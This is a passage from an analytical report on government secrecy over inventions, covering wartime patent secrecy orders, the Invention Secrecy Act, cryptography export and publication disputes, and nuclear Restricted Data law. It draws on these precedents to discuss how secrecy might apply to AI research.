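| Synthetic resins and rubber | 29% | 62% |
| Hydrocarbon chemistry, including fuels | 26% | 52% |
| Radio antennas | 21% | 56% |

Most of these fields also had civilian uses. Rubber companies faced compelled sharing and compelled secrecy at the same time. They had to explain their methods to one another, while the Patent Office kept many of the field's inventions from everyone else. The government wanted the knowledge to spread only among its suppliers.

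### How Gross measured the effects

Gross, an economist at Duke University, searched the archives of three wartime agencies and identified 8,475 of the secret applications, about three quarters of the total. By 1979, 6,353 of these had become patents. The archives also list roughly 19,000 applications that reviewers considered but decided not to restrict. These are a useful comparison group because if secret patents did worse than ordinary ones but the reviewed, unrestricted ones did not, the review itself did not cause the difference. Gross left out the Manhattan Project's patents because they stayed secret long after the war.

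Reviewers picked out the important inventions for secrecy, so a simple comparison of secret and ordinary patents would mislead. Secret patents eventually received about two and a half more citations from later patents than others of the same type and year. The average for all patents was 4.6. Examiners usually added these citations, so a citation shows that the later invention was closely related to the earlier one, but does not prove that the later inventor had read the earlier patent.

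The most direct effect of the secrecy orders was to delay patents. Secret applications from 1940 took roughly twice as long to become patents as others in the same field, a delay of about two and a half years. The delay fell to 1.3 years for applications from 1942 and 0.8 years for those from 1943. For 1944 and 1945, it was too small to distinguish from chance.

### Firms that left the field

Gross examined whether patent owners filed any patents in a field after the war, and how this varied with the share of their wartime applications that had been made secret. His sample contains 727 combinations of owner and field in which the owner had patented in the field before 1940 and received at least one secrecy order there during the war.

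The table gives the estimated change, in percentage points, in an owner's likelihood of patenting in a field. Each estimate compares an owner whose wartime applications in that field all became secret with one who had almost none made secret.

| Owners | 1946–50 | 1951–55 | 1956–60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | −27 | −30 | −25 |
| Without OSRD research contracts | −40 | −38 | −26 |
| With OSRD research contracts | +12 | +9 | +3 |
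| Fewer than 20 patents before 1940 | −67 | −65 | −40 |
| 20 or more patents before 1940 | −22 | −18 | −18 |

The figures for OSRD contractors and for large owners could have arisen by chance. The others are statistically significant, although the effect came mainly from owners with more than three quarters of their applications in a field made secret. The estimate for small owners may be too high, because those who later faced the most secrecy already seemed less likely to patent in the affected fields in 1935–39. That gap was 27 points, but it was imprecisely estimated.

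Some owners stopped patenting altogether. Gross estimates that complete secrecy made an owner 27 percentage points less likely to file any patent in 1946–50, and 36 points less likely in 1951–55. The effect was again stronger for small owners, and for those whose earlier patents had all been in one area. A workshop that made only antennas could not move its engineers to another field the way a large electrical company could move its engineers off radar.

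The policy ended in 1945, yet it still affected firms in the late 1950s. Gross suggests the effect lasted because firms that had lost their specialists and equipment in a field found them expensive to replace. The return of secrecy orders in the early 1950s may also have deterred some firms.

These firms might have kept inventing but stopped applying for patents, and patent records can't show whether they did. Gross makes the reasonable but indirect inference that at least some firms did cut research. Earlier work suggests that large firms are the most likely to switch from patents to trade secrets, but in this case small firms reacted most.

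### Missing products and later inventions

Secrecy also seems to have kept some products off the market. Gross took 572 chemical terms that first appeared in patent titles during the war and searched for them in the catalogues of Du Pont, the country's largest chemical manufacturer. Forty-five of the terms came from secret patents. None of these was in the 1944 catalogue, and only one was in the 1946 edition. If they had appeared at the same rate as the other new terms, there would have been about four in 1944 and five in 1946. By 1955 the difference had almost disappeared.

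This evidence is suggestive at best, because it comes from one company and depends on a few missing words. The gap came mostly from other companies' patents, so Du Pont may have been buying fewer outside inventions during the war. Customers may also have found substitutes for whatever was missing.

The effect on later inventors is harder to isolate, and Gross used the mass release to estimate it. Suppose one company applied for a radio patent in November 1940 and another in April 1945, and both received secrecy orders soon after applying. The release in November 1945 ended five years of secrecy for the first invention and seven months for the second. Gross compared secret patents from each year with other patents of the same year and type. If long secrecy discourages later invention, the early secret patents should have led to less of it, relative to their comparison patents, than the late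 ones did.

Among patents whose owners had no OSRD contracts, secret patents from 1940 were 6.5 percentage points less likely ever to be cited than patents that reviewers had considered and left open. Secret patents from 1945 were 6.4 points more likely to be cited, a swing of 12.9 points. The 1945 result is what one would expect if reviewers were choosing important inventions and secrecy had little time to harm them. The patents left open showed no such pattern, and neither did owners' citations to their own earlier work, which secrecy could not have hidden from them.

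As the war went on, reviewers ordered secrecy for a growing share of the applications they saw, and Gross found no change in features such as length that tend to predict citations. Both facts are evidence against the explanation that the later secret patents look better because reviewers became choosier.

Contractors' patents showed no loss of citations. NBER's *WWII Policy Kept Patents Secret, Slowed Innovation* (2019), a summary of an earlier draft of the study, gives a likely reason: contractors could sometimes get permission to share secret inventions with others doing government work. Contractors held 60 to 80 per cent of the secret patents. When Gross combined their patents with those of non-contractors, the effect on citations disappeared, so the damage to later invention was limited to a minority of the inventions that the government made secret.

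The damage also seems to have been temporary. Patents kept secret only briefly were much more likely than those kept secret longer to be cited by inventions that followed three or four years later, but from the fifth year there was no clear difference. Gross calls this a missing generation of follow-on inventions, meaning inventors lost a few years of building on the secret work but did not forget it. The evidence for the war years is thin because the Patent Office began printing citations only in February 1947.

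To get around that gap, Gross also counted how often later patent titles used new terms from wartime patents. Terms from secret patents of 1940 appeared in about 60 per cent fewer titles than terms from patents that reviewers had left open. The difference again reversed for patents from 1943 and 1944. The number of terms is small, but the pattern agrees with the citation results.

This evidence does not show that whole industries suffered. Before, during and after the war, the fields with the most secrecy orders grew faster than fields without any, apart from a dip in 1946–48 that demobilisation could explain. If one firm left a field, others may have taken its place.

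### Did the secrets stay secret?

Gross also tested whether the policy achieved its main purpose of keeping inventions secret. He collected 1,143 word stems that first appeared in patent titles from 1940–45, nearly 100 of them in secret patents, and removed those already in common use. He then tracked the rest from 1935 to 1955 in the full text of non-secret patents and the millions of books that Google has scanned. His examples are "radar", "fission" and "penicillin". If secret inventions were leaking into public discussion, their vocabulary should have spread during the war.

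Until 1945, words from secret patents were no more common than other new words, in patents or in books. Then their use jumped and stayed high. In books, an ordinary new word gained about 0.06 uses per million words of text after 1945, and a word from a secret patent gained roughly 0.4 more than that. Words from patents that reviewers had considered for secrecy but left open showed no extra increase in books, which suggests that the jump was not simply due to growing interest in military technology.

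This is good evidence that wartime secrecy as a whole limited public discussion, but how much the secrecy orders contributed is much less certain. The government also classified its own research, and the Office of Censorship asked newspapers and broadcasters not to discuss new weapons and inspected mail leaving the country. Officials also controlled who could travel abroad. These restrictions loosened at the same time. The jump in books began in 1945, but most of the secrecy orders did not end until 30 November, so something other than their mass release probably started it. The atomic bomb alone would have put "fission" into many books.

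Words are also an imperfect sign of what people knew. Alexander Fleming named penicillin in a 1929 scientific paper, and physicists openly discussed fission in 1939. The secrecy orders protected particular methods, and an author could mention penicillin without knowing how to produce it in a deep tank.

Above all, printed books cannot show what an enemy learned by other means. A spy who copied a secret application would not have published it, and neither would a German engineer who found the same solution independently. Germany did develop its own radar. To judge whether secrecy denied the enemy anything, a historian would have to compare the secret applications with German and Japanese technology at the time, which Gross did not attempt.

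For the same reason, the study cannot show whether the secrecy did more good than harm. Gross measured some of the losses to American inventors, but nobody has measured the military benefit. Keeping one improvement in radar from Germany might have justified the whole programme. But most of the inventions may have been useless to an enemy that lacked the materials or time to build them. Gross concludes that the policy appears to have met its security aim and leaves readers to weigh the losses.

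### Applying the wartime model to AI

In August 1945, officials discussing a peacetime version of the programme feared that it would lead inventors to hide their inventions instead of patenting them. Secrecy orders could have the same effect on AI developers that still file many patents. Such orders already can't reach most of the work of developers that file few.

The permits are a more promising precedent for AI. They let contractors go on using and sharing secret inventions, and the contractors' fields show little sign of harm. A government that made a capability advance secret could likewise let a few approved AI developers work on it together and give outside safety researchers access. Small companies and universities without approval would probably lose out, much as small firms without government contracts lost most in the 1940s. Secrecy could therefore unintentionally strengthen the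 largest developers.

Orders on AI techniques would also need to end sooner. Secret patent applications from 1940 were delayed by an extra two and a half years on average. At the 2012–2023 pace of progress, the computing power needed for a given result would fall about 13-fold in that time, and many techniques would be obsolete or rediscovered. Under the wartime rule, one agency could impose secrecy but all four had to agree to lift it, which would keep such orders in force long after they had stopped protecting anything. A better rule would let each order expire within months unless the agencies agreed to renew it.

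## The Invention Secrecy Act since 1951

Nestor (2026) explains in *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete* that peace with Japan would have ended the government's wartime power to keep inventions secret and released those still under secrecy orders. Congress replaced that power with the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, which also applies in peacetime and is still in force. About 6,500 inventions are now secret under the Act. Most come from government laboratories and contractors, but it also covers people who invent with their own money. Its best-known private targets were cryptographers in the 1970s. Like many AI researchers today, they worked in an open research field that the government also considered a matter of national security.

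### How an order works

The test for secrecy depends on whether the government has a property interest in the invention, usually because it paid for the work. If it does, the head of the interested agency need only believe that publication "might" harm national security. For a private invention, the commissioner of patents must first suspect harm and show the application to the defence agencies, and one of them must then conclude that publication "would be" harmful. In either case, the U.S. Code's *Secrecy of Certain Inventions and Filing Applications in Foreign Country* requires the commissioner to issue a secrecy order once an agency has reached the required opinion.

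An order restricts the inventor as it did during the war, and a deliberate breach carries the same maximum fine and prison term. The Patent Office can also declare the invention abandoned, in which case the inventor loses both the patent and any claim against the government. Inventors still need permission to seek a foreign patent, but if the invention is not under an order, this requirement now ends six months after they file an American application.

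The USPTO notice *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2025) distinguishes three types of secrecy order. The Federation of American Scientists' table *Invention Secrecy Activity* lists the USPTO's count of each type for the fiscal year that ended in September 2024.

| Type | What it covers | New orders, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Technical data under export control; the owner can still use the data widely and apply for patents in certain countries | 145 |
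| 2 | Classified information, which the owner must handle like any other classified material | 103 |
| 3 | Cases that fit neither of the other types, including orders from agencies outside the Defense Department | 108 |

An order lasts one year, but the agency that requested it can renew it any number of times by declaring that the national interest still requires secrecy. Wartime orders had no expiry date, so Gross counts the annual review among the main changes Congress made in 1951. But the Act suspends that review during a war or a declared national emergency. President Truman had declared an emergency over Korea in December 1950, and it did not formally end until September 1978. Orders then continued for another six months, so the yearly limit had no practical effect until 1979.

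The other main change was a right of appeal. An inventor can petition the Patent Office to lift or loosen an order and can then appeal to the secretary of commerce. But the office forwards each petition to the relevant defence agency for a decision, and the inventor may not know why the agency wanted secrecy. The office expects only about five petitions a year to lift an order, and about twenty for permission to disclose an invention or some other change.

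### Claiming compensation

The 1940 law paid inventors only if the government used their inventions. Under the 1951 Act, they can also claim for the damage that secrecy caused. The U.S. Code lets inventors apply for compensation to the agency that requested the order once the Patent Office has confirmed that it would otherwise grant the patent. If the two sides cannot agree, the agency may pay up to 75 per cent of what it considers fair, and inventors can sue for the rest of what they claim. Inventors who have not applied to the agency can instead wait for the patent and then sue directly in the Court of Federal Claims.

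Budimir and Desanka Damnjanovic applied in 2007 for a patent on a way to protect aircraft from heat-seeking missiles, and the Air Force had the invention made secret. In May 2014 they sued for compensation. They also argued that the Act violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech because they could not describe the invention to potential customers. The court dismissed the free-speech claim in September 2015. The government had by then lifted its secrecy orders, so the judge held that the harm was in the past and the couple no longer had standing, meaning a sufficient stake in the question. That December, more than eight years after the couple applied for the patent, the government settled the rest of the case for $63,000, according to the Federation of American Scientists, so no court decided how much the secrecy had cost them.

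An inventor whose product never reached the market has no sales figures to prove a loss, and courts will not award speculative damages, according to *Your patent sucks* (Hansen, 2026), a video by a patent attorney. A claim can also fail if it depends on classified facts that the government refuses to reveal. In *Halpern v. United States* (1958), a federal appeals court allowed closed hearings, but only if they created no serious risk of exposing military secrets.

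Nestor points out that these rules leave almost no good time to challenge an order on free-speech grounds. While the order is in force, secrecy may keep the evidence out of court, and once the government lifts the order, the inventor loses standing. Nestor proposes that Congress preserve the inventor's right to bring the challenge afterwards. Until it does, the government can avoid a ruling on the Act by withdrawing any order that looks hard to defend.

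### Orders in force

For many years, the Federation of American Scientists, a research organisation, has used freedom of information law to obtain figures from the Patent Office. The table here draws on its reports for 2006, 2016, 2017 and 2018, and on its own table for 2023 and 2024.

| Fiscal year | In force at year's end | New | Rescinded | New orders on private inventors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
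| 2006 | 4,942 | 108 | 81 | 29 |
| 2016 | 5,680 | 121 | 20 | 49 |
| 2017 | 5,784 | 132 | 28 | 39 |
| 2018 | 5,792 | 85 | 77 | 43 |
| 2023 | 6,155 | 125 | 27 | 25 |
| 2024 | 6,471 | 356 | 40 | 0 |
| 2025 | 6,543 | 102 | 30 | 18 |

The 2025 total and private-inventor figure come from Hansen. The other two figures for 2025 come from *National Security and the Suppression of Invention* (2024), an unsigned web article whose stated date is earlier than the figures it reports. Those two figures do account exactly for the change in the total since 2024.

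Few patent applications now receive a secrecy order. Gross counts 1,171 orders among 5.8 million applications between 2005 and 2015, or about one in 5,000, compared with one in 25 during the Second World War. The number of orders in force keeps growing because agencies seldom lift them. From 2020 to 2024, the Patent Office imposed 674 orders and rescinded 81. Release may also come too late to help the inventor much. When the Federation of American Scientists asked whether any of the inventions released in 2018 had since received a patent, the office said it had no record of one.

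The jump in 2024 came mainly from the Navy, which requested 168 of the 356 new orders, and the Air Force, which requested 113. The table includes no reason for the jump. None of the 356 orders applied to a private inventor.

### What the government does not disclose

The figures break down orders by agency and type, but not by technology. No order on an AI invention appears to have become public, but this is weak evidence that none exists, because an inventor under an order is forbidden to describe the invention.

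The current criteria for choosing inventions are also secret. Patent Office staff screen applications against a list of sensitive technologies, and the most recent version publicly available in full dates from 1971. Nestor describes entries for chemical weapons and combat vehicles, but also for solar generators, inflatable boats and any weapons system whose components produce "a unique result or results". The government released a 2009 version with everything blacked out except the broad headings, which match those of 1971. Britain published a similar list in 2008 with few deletions, so the US government could probably reveal more of its own without much risk. AI developers cannot reliably tell in advance which techniques might lead to a secrecy order.

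Even an inventor who is certain that an invention is dangerous may be wrong about whether the government will order it kept secret. In *Farag v. DTRA* (2007), the applicant said he had devised a cheap, fast way to separate the uranium isotope used in nuclear bombs, and asked the government to make it secret. The Defense and Energy Departments refused, so he sued to force them to do it. He later added a demand for $500 million, the amount he thought a secrecy order would have entitled him to. The court ruled that the danger from somebody reading his application was too remote to give him standing.

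### The proposal to protect economic security

In 2012 the Patent Office asked the public whether secrecy orders should also protect "economic security", an idea the House of Representatives had raised. Gross explains that the term meant making sure American companies received the full benefit of their research. The office normally publishes an application 18 months after filing, often before deciding whether to grant a patent, so foreign competitors can study an invention while its owner is still waiting for protection.

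The office asked how such a scheme would affect American business, companies with foreign operations, and inventors who rely on published patents to keep up with their field. Industry and legal groups objected that inventors would lose access to technical information, and that companies could not sell a product if taking it apart would reveal the secret invention. They also expected companies to do less research or to stop applying for patents. Contractors had raised a related worry in the 1940s, that secrecy would let foreign firms reach the world market first.

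Congress did not adopt the proposal. It would have suited AI capability advances better than the present Act does, since a cheaper way to train a model has clear commercial value even if its military value is uncertain. But it was so broad that it would also have covered much of the country's ordinary industrial research.

### The orders against Davida and Nicolai

In April 1978 the Patent Office imposed secrecy orders on two encryption inventions at the request of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones. One was a device for encrypting computer data. George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, had developed it with a grant from the National Science Foundation, a civilian agency. The other was the Phasorphone, an inexpensive voice scrambler for telephones and radios, which Carl Nicolai and three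 partners had designed at their own expense.

Both sets of inventors protested publicly. Davida's university objected that the order interfered with academic research, and the government withdrew it in June. Nicolai and his partners, who had no university to support them, took their case to the press and to Congress, and the government did not withdraw their order until October. A Milwaukee administrator later questioned before Congress whether the executive branch should have the power to stop a citizen from publishing.

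The inventors had drawn the NSA's attention by applying for patents. In 1979 the agency's director said that if "the individual had elected to publish in academic journals", nobody would have considered a secrecy order. The government had no comparable procedure for reviewing journal articles before publication, and it could not easily make an idea secret once it was in print.

Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman devised RSA, an encryption method that later protected much of the traffic on the internet, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1977. *Scientific American* described it that August, before the institute applied for a patent in December. American law allowed up to a year between publication and application, so they could still obtain an American patent, although they gave up most foreign rights. By the time the Patent Office received the application, thousands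 of readers had asked for the full paper.

Nestor argues that a 2013 patent law reform widened this gap in the Act. The reform extended the one-year allowance to more kinds of disclosure, including use or sale abroad, and gave inventors a reason to publish early so that a rival's later publication could not defeat their application. Many other countries still refuse to patent an invention that is already public, so companies that want worldwide protection usually file first, and theirs are the inventions the Act can still reach before publication.

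Screeners also failed to notice that some inventions were already public. Early in 1987 the Patent Office, acting for the Army, ordered secrecy for an electronic method of proving one's identity. Shamir and two colleagues had developed it in Israel and had already lectured on it to foreign audiences. The office withdrew the order soon afterwards.

### Voluntary review of research papers

After the failures of 1978, the NSA tried to reach an agreement with researchers. In 1981, a study group organised by the American Council on Education, which represents universities, recommended a voluntary system. Researchers would send cryptography papers to the NSA before publication, and the agency could suggest changes or ask them not to publish, but they would be free to refuse. Davida, a member of the group, dissented because he thought there was no good case for restraining research outside government.

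Many researchers took part in the review, and the NSA seldom objected. The review kept relations civil and let the agency see new work early, but it did not keep the subject secret, and academic cryptography grew quickly during the 1980s. Outsiders cannot tell how much the review achieved, because they do not know what the agency would have liked to suppress but chose not to mention.

A single participant could easily defeat a request for secrecy, as a 1989 dispute showed. Xerox held back a paper on fast encryption software by its researcher Ralph Merkle after the NSA objected to publication, but copies had already gone to reviewers. One reached John Gilmore, a programmer and privacy campaigner, who posted it on the internet. The NSA had persuaded Xerox, but it did not have agreements with everyone who held a copy.

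### Court fights over exporting code

The government had more control over encryption products than over papers, because export rules classed encryption software as a munition. A programmer who sent it abroad without a licence, or put it where foreigners could download it, risked prosecution. In 1994 the State Department let an engineer, Phil Karn, export a book containing the source code (the human-readable text) of several encryption programs, but refused to let him export a disk with the same code. Karn sued and lost in a federal district court in 1996.

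Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student at Berkeley, had more success. He wanted to publish an encryption program he had written and a paper explaining it. The government told him he needed a licence, and he sued in 1995. A district judge held that source code is speech, and that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint, meaning a ban imposed before anyone has spoken. In 1999 an appeals panel agreed by two votes to one, but the full court withdrew that decision to rehear the case. The government relaxed its rules in January 2000, before the rehearing could take place. A different appeals court ruled that April, in *Junger v. Daley*, that the First Amendment protects source code, but it did not decide whether the export rules were lawful, and the Supreme Court never settled the matter.

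The controls, which were meant to keep strong encryption from foreigners, did affect what companies sold. To avoid making two products or applying for individual licences, some American firms offered foreign customers software with deliberately short keys. In 1995 a French researcher broke one message protected by the export version of the Netscape browser in about eight days. Some software still supported the weak settings many years after the rules ended. In 2015 researchers found that attackers could make some modern browsers and websites use them, which put Americans at risk too.

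### The Data Encryption Standard

With the Data Encryption Standard (DES), the government helped spread a protective technique while keeping part of the reasoning behind it secret. IBM designed the cipher in the early 1970s, after the National Bureau of Standards asked for a way to protect unclassified data. The NSA advised on the design. The bureau adopted the cipher in 1977 and published the whole method, so anyone could build it. IBM offered free licences to its patents for equipment that followed the standard.

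The design contained tables, called S-boxes, that scramble small groups of bits. IBM and the NSA did not explain how the designers had chosen the numbers in them. Critics suspected that the NSA had hidden a weakness in the tables that only it could exploit.

In 1990 Eli Biham and Shamir, working in Israel, published differential cryptanalysis, a powerful way to attack ciphers of this kind. An attacker encrypts many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way and studies how the results differ. Certain patterns appear slightly more often than chance would predict, and they gradually reveal the secret key. Biham and Shamir broke several ciphers easily, but DES resisted unusually well, and even small changes to its S-boxes could make it much weaker.

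Don Coppersmith, one of the IBM designers, explained the reason in 1994. The team had known about the attack by 1974 and had chosen the S-boxes to withstand it. After discussions with the NSA, IBM kept quiet because publishing the design criteria would have revealed the attack, which worked against many other ciphers. Rediscovery therefore took about sixteen years, far longer than anyone could expect for most AI techniques.

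DES users were protected without having to understand how, but designers elsewhere did not know that their ciphers needed the same protection. The Japanese company NTT published a fast cipher called FEAL in 1987, and Biham and Shamir's method broke it. The secrecy also made it hard to trust a part of DES that turned out to be sound.

The cipher's 56-bit key was a weakness. It allowed about 72 quadrillion possible keys, while an earlier IBM cipher had used a 128-bit key. A Senate committee reported in 1978 that the NSA had convinced IBM the shorter key was enough. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, cryptographers at Stanford, had already warned that a wealthy organisation could build a machine to try every key. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built one for less than $250,000 and found a DES key in under three days. The NSA's advice had thus strengthened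 the cipher in one respect and weakened it in another, and outsiders could promptly assess only the part whose reasoning was public.

Similarly, if a government's researchers found a way around the safety training of many AI models, they could give developers a defence without publishing the attack. Developers would have more reason to trust the defence if independent specialists with access to the secret reasoning had checked it, a safeguard that DES users lacked.

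### Developers that never apply for a patent

A House committee complained in 1980 that private inventors had to choose between publishing without protection and seeking a patent that the government might withhold. A company can instead keep its technique as a trade secret. Because it never applies for a patent, it receives no secrecy order, and it can legally publish the technique later or share it with a partner, unless another law or a contract forbids it.

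This matters less for weapons, because the government is usually the customer and can impose secrecy through its contracts. Leading AI developers do most of their work outside such contracts. Widening the list of sensitive technologies or lowering the threshold for secrecy orders would have little effect on developers that rarely file patent applications. To cover a technique that exists only in a company's code and its engineers' heads, a government would need a law that applies to the information itself, as American nuclear law does.

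## Nuclear technology: secrecy by default, compulsory licences and shared safety locks

American nuclear law can require secrecy from a scientist who has never applied for a patent or worked for the government. The same law allowed officials to make owners of civilian atomic patents license them to others. Rubber makers faced both compelled secrecy and compelled sharing for a few years during the Second World War, but the nuclear industry faced both for decades. From the 1960s, the United States also had to decide whether to help other countries, including the Soviet Union, protect their nuclear weapons against unauthorised use.

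### The physicists' own secrecy

In early 1939 physicists found that a uranium atom releases neutrons when it splits, and that these could split more atoms in a chain reaction. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee at Columbia University, feared that Germany would use the discovery to build a bomb. In February he began asking colleagues to stop publishing. Quist writes in *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act* that most American and British researchers were receptive. But Szilard could not reach an agreement with Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris, some Americans disagreed too, and the plan failed that year.

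Szilard and others began withholding papers in 1940, without government help. When they raised the matter with a federal advisory committee in April, an admiral attending as an observer suggested that the scientists impose whatever censorship they thought necessary. In June the physicist Gregory Breit set up a committee to review papers on fission before publication. It sent the sensitive ones to only a few researchers and planned to publish them later under their original dates, so that their authors would still get credit for being first. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), which examines nuclear law as a precedent for classifying AI research, quotes Enrico Fermi's later remark that secrecy "was not started by generals, was not started by security officers", but by physicists, Szilard above all.

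The most important of the withheld papers concerned graphite. A reactor needs a material that slows neutrons, and American measurements showed that graphite would do this well without absorbing too many. German scientists made similar measurements, got the wrong answer and turned to heavy water, which they never obtained in sufficient quantity. Quist suggests that the German programme might have gone quite differently if its scientists had seen the American result.

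That may overstate what secrecy achieved. Another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, traced the error to impurities in the graphite, but the German army thought sufficiently pure graphite would cost too much. The American paper might have persuaded the army that the expense was worthwhile, or it might have changed nothing.

A second withheld paper, by Louis Turner of Princeton, proposed making a new fissionable element in a reactor, which might be easier than enriching uranium. Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker sent the German army a similar idea that July, so rediscovery took a few months at most. The gap in the journals also alerted the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov, who noticed in 1942 that Americans had stopped publishing on fission and warned Stalin that they were probably building a bomb.

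Szilard's plan depended on a small field whose members mostly shared his fear of Germany, and on a few journal editors who could hold papers back. An AI researcher can post a paper online without an editor's approval, and competing companies employ many of the people who could make the same discovery.

### Restricted Data

The army took over the bomb project in 1942 and allowed each person to know only what the job required. Quist reports that this rule seriously delayed the work at least once, and allegedly almost caused an accidental chain reaction at a uranium plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee. Richard Feynman, who inspected the Oak Ridge plants for the Los Alamos laboratory, later recalled that nobody had told the staff how stored uranium could become dangerous. Secrecy about the weapon had kept this safety information from them until Feynman insisted on explaining it.

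After the war, Congress wanted to keep control of the bomb without stifling physics. The first draft of the new law left basic science free and restricted only the related technical information, but nobody could find a workable line between them. In early 1946, news of Soviet spying in Canada and the United States strengthened the case for strict control. Congress restricted nearly all information about atomic energy in the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, while acknowledging in its opening lines that nobody could yet determine how civilian atomic energy would affect society.

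The Act called this information Restricted Data. The category covered the manufacture and use of atomic weapons, the production of the material that fuels them, and the use of that material to generate power. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which is still in force, replaced the first law but kept the category almost unchanged, adding weapon design by name.

Restricted Data is secret from the start, whoever produces it, whereas other government information becomes secret when an official classifies it. Quist explains that a new discovery about atomic energy might be so dangerous that the country needs control of it before any official has had time to review it. The Act doesn't forbid making such a discovery, only sharing it with unauthorised people. In principle, a scientist without a security clearance could produce Restricted Data and then have no right to keep it.

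According to Zhang and Henderson's *AI “Born Secret”?*, passing on Restricted Data is a crime if the person means to injure the United States or has reason to believe that someone will use the data to do so. The attorney general can also ask a court to stop anyone about to break the law.

Information leaves the category when the government declassifies it. Under the 1946 Act, officials could do this only if publication would not adversely affect the country's defence and security, so even a slight harm counted against release. In 1954 Congress changed the test to "undue risk", which let officials accept a small danger in exchange for a large benefit, such as a civilian power industry. Congress also required them to keep reviewing what they could release. Information about the military use of weapons can move into a category called Formerly Restricted Data, which is still secret despite its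 name, but which military personnel can see with an ordinary military clearance.

Companies could also get access to secret nuclear information without it being declassified. In 1955 the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that ran the nuclear programme, began issuing permits that let firms use Restricted Data on civilian technology in their own business. A firm designing a power reactor could learn what the government knew, but had to keep it secret.

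### When private researchers came under the rule

The government has seldom had to enforce the Act against private researchers, because most of them did what officials asked.

| Date | Who produced the information | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1950 | The physicist Hans Bethe, in an article for *Scientific American* on the hydrogen bomb | At the commission's request, the magazine cut several sentences and destroyed 3,000 printed copies |
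| Mid-to-late 1960s | Four companies studying gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium | The commission asked them to stop, and they did |
| Early 1970s | KMS Fusion, a company working on laser fusion | Officials considered some of its technology classified |
| 1979 | Howard Morland, in an article for *The Progressive* on the hydrogen bomb | The government sued to prevent publication, then dropped the case |
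| 2001 | The developers of SILEX, a laser method of enriching uranium | The energy secretary ruled that some of their information was Restricted Data |

Not all of these people were outsiders. Bethe had led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, and the centrifuge companies had begun their research under government permits. The clearest cases involve new inventions by private firms, and officials remember few. Secrecy News, a newsletter of the Federation of American Scientists, reported that SILEX was the only one, but published a correction after two classification officials recalled KMS Fusion and another laser method. Under rules issued in 1998, the energy secretary or the deputy secretary must now personally make each decision to classify such work, and do so in writing.

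Officials can enforce a law that makes information secret from the moment it is created only if they learn that the information exists. In 1972 the commission published a notice telling anyone working on isotope separation to report as soon as they had shown that a method worked, so that it could advise them on secrecy. Such contacts probably gave the doctrine much of its practical force, since a company that hoped for government permits or contracts had little to gain from resisting.

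The centrifuge decision shows why such requests are hard to judge even in hindsight. Private American research stopped, while Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands agreed in 1970 to develop centrifuges together. Their company, Urenco, now enriches uranium in New Mexico. But the fear behind the American request was justified. In the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, an engineer who had worked for a Dutch subcontractor, took centrifuge designs home to Pakistan, which used them in its weapons programme.

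### The Progressive case

Only one private party has refused to keep nuclear information secret and ended up in court. In 1979 the journalist Morland wrote an article explaining the principle of the hydrogen bomb, which he had worked out from public sources and from interviews with scientists and Energy Department employees. The department accepted that much of the material was public, but the government argued that the danger lay in concepts "never heretofore disclosed in conjunction with one another".

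Judge Robert Warren granted a preliminary injunction with evident reluctance. Zhang and Henderson point out that he asked little about the magazine's intentions. Once the government had shown the article could injure the country, Warren treated the publisher as having reason to believe it would. This reading of the law gives little protection to someone who publishes in good faith.

The lawsuit failed to keep the information secret. By suing, the government revealed that Morland was broadly right. A researcher then found a detailed weapons report on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library, where officials had placed it by mistake. In September a Wisconsin newspaper printed a letter with much the same information as the article. The government abandoned the case, the court lifted the injunction, and *The Progressive* published the article in November.

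The appeals court therefore never ruled on whether the government can make private work secret from birth, and Warren's decision does not bind other judges. Even a final judgment might not have settled that question because the dispute, as Secrecy News notes, concerned information the government had already produced and classified. No court has decided whether the doctrine covers a private researcher's discovery of something the government did not know. Even so, Zhang and Henderson think it could cover an AI model that can reproduce weapon designs.

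### How much the secrecy achieved

Spies inside the Manhattan Project helped the Soviet Union build its first atomic bomb, which it tested in August 1949, only three years after Congress created Restricted Data. Britain, France and China had tested bombs by 1964. Nine states now have nuclear weapons, far fewer than many people expected in the 1960s. Mark and Scher add that there are no widely publicised reports of a terrorist group obtaining one.

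It's hard to credit secrecy with much of this. Mark and Scher acknowledge that the basic science was public before the war and that building a bomb took infrastructure. Enriched uranium and plutonium are hard to make, require large plants and are subject to international inspection. Zhang and Henderson recall that in 1976 a Princeton undergraduate, John Aristotle Phillips, designed a bomb on paper from public information, but he had no way to fuel it. Secrecy about how to produce the material may have mattered more than secrecy about the weapon. Physical barriers offer less protection for an AI technique, because a competitor who learns it may already own the necessary chips.

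The harms of secrecy are easier to identify. *Some Adverse Impacts of Classification*, another chapter of Quist's work, concludes that needless secrecy about fallout from weapons tests in the 1950s and 1960s probably did much to destroy public trust in the Atomic Energy Commission. People living downwind had an obvious interest in this information, which would have done little to help a foreign bomb-maker. Secrecy also made spying harder to prosecute. To prosecute Julius and Ethel Rosenberg in 1951, the government had to declassify some of the data it wanted to protect.

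### No patents on weapons, compulsory licences for reactors

Patents posed a problem for Congress in 1946 because patenting an invention would have published it. *Patents and Atomic Energy*, a legal article on the Act, reports that some critics vaguely favoured a class of permanently secret patents, and calls the idea absurd because the first lawsuit over such a patent would have caused chaos. Congress instead cancelled existing patents on inventions useful only for atomic weapons or for producing their fuel, and barred new ones. Inventors had to report such inventions to the government but could claim compensation or an award. The 1954 Act narrowed the ban to inventions useful only in weapons.

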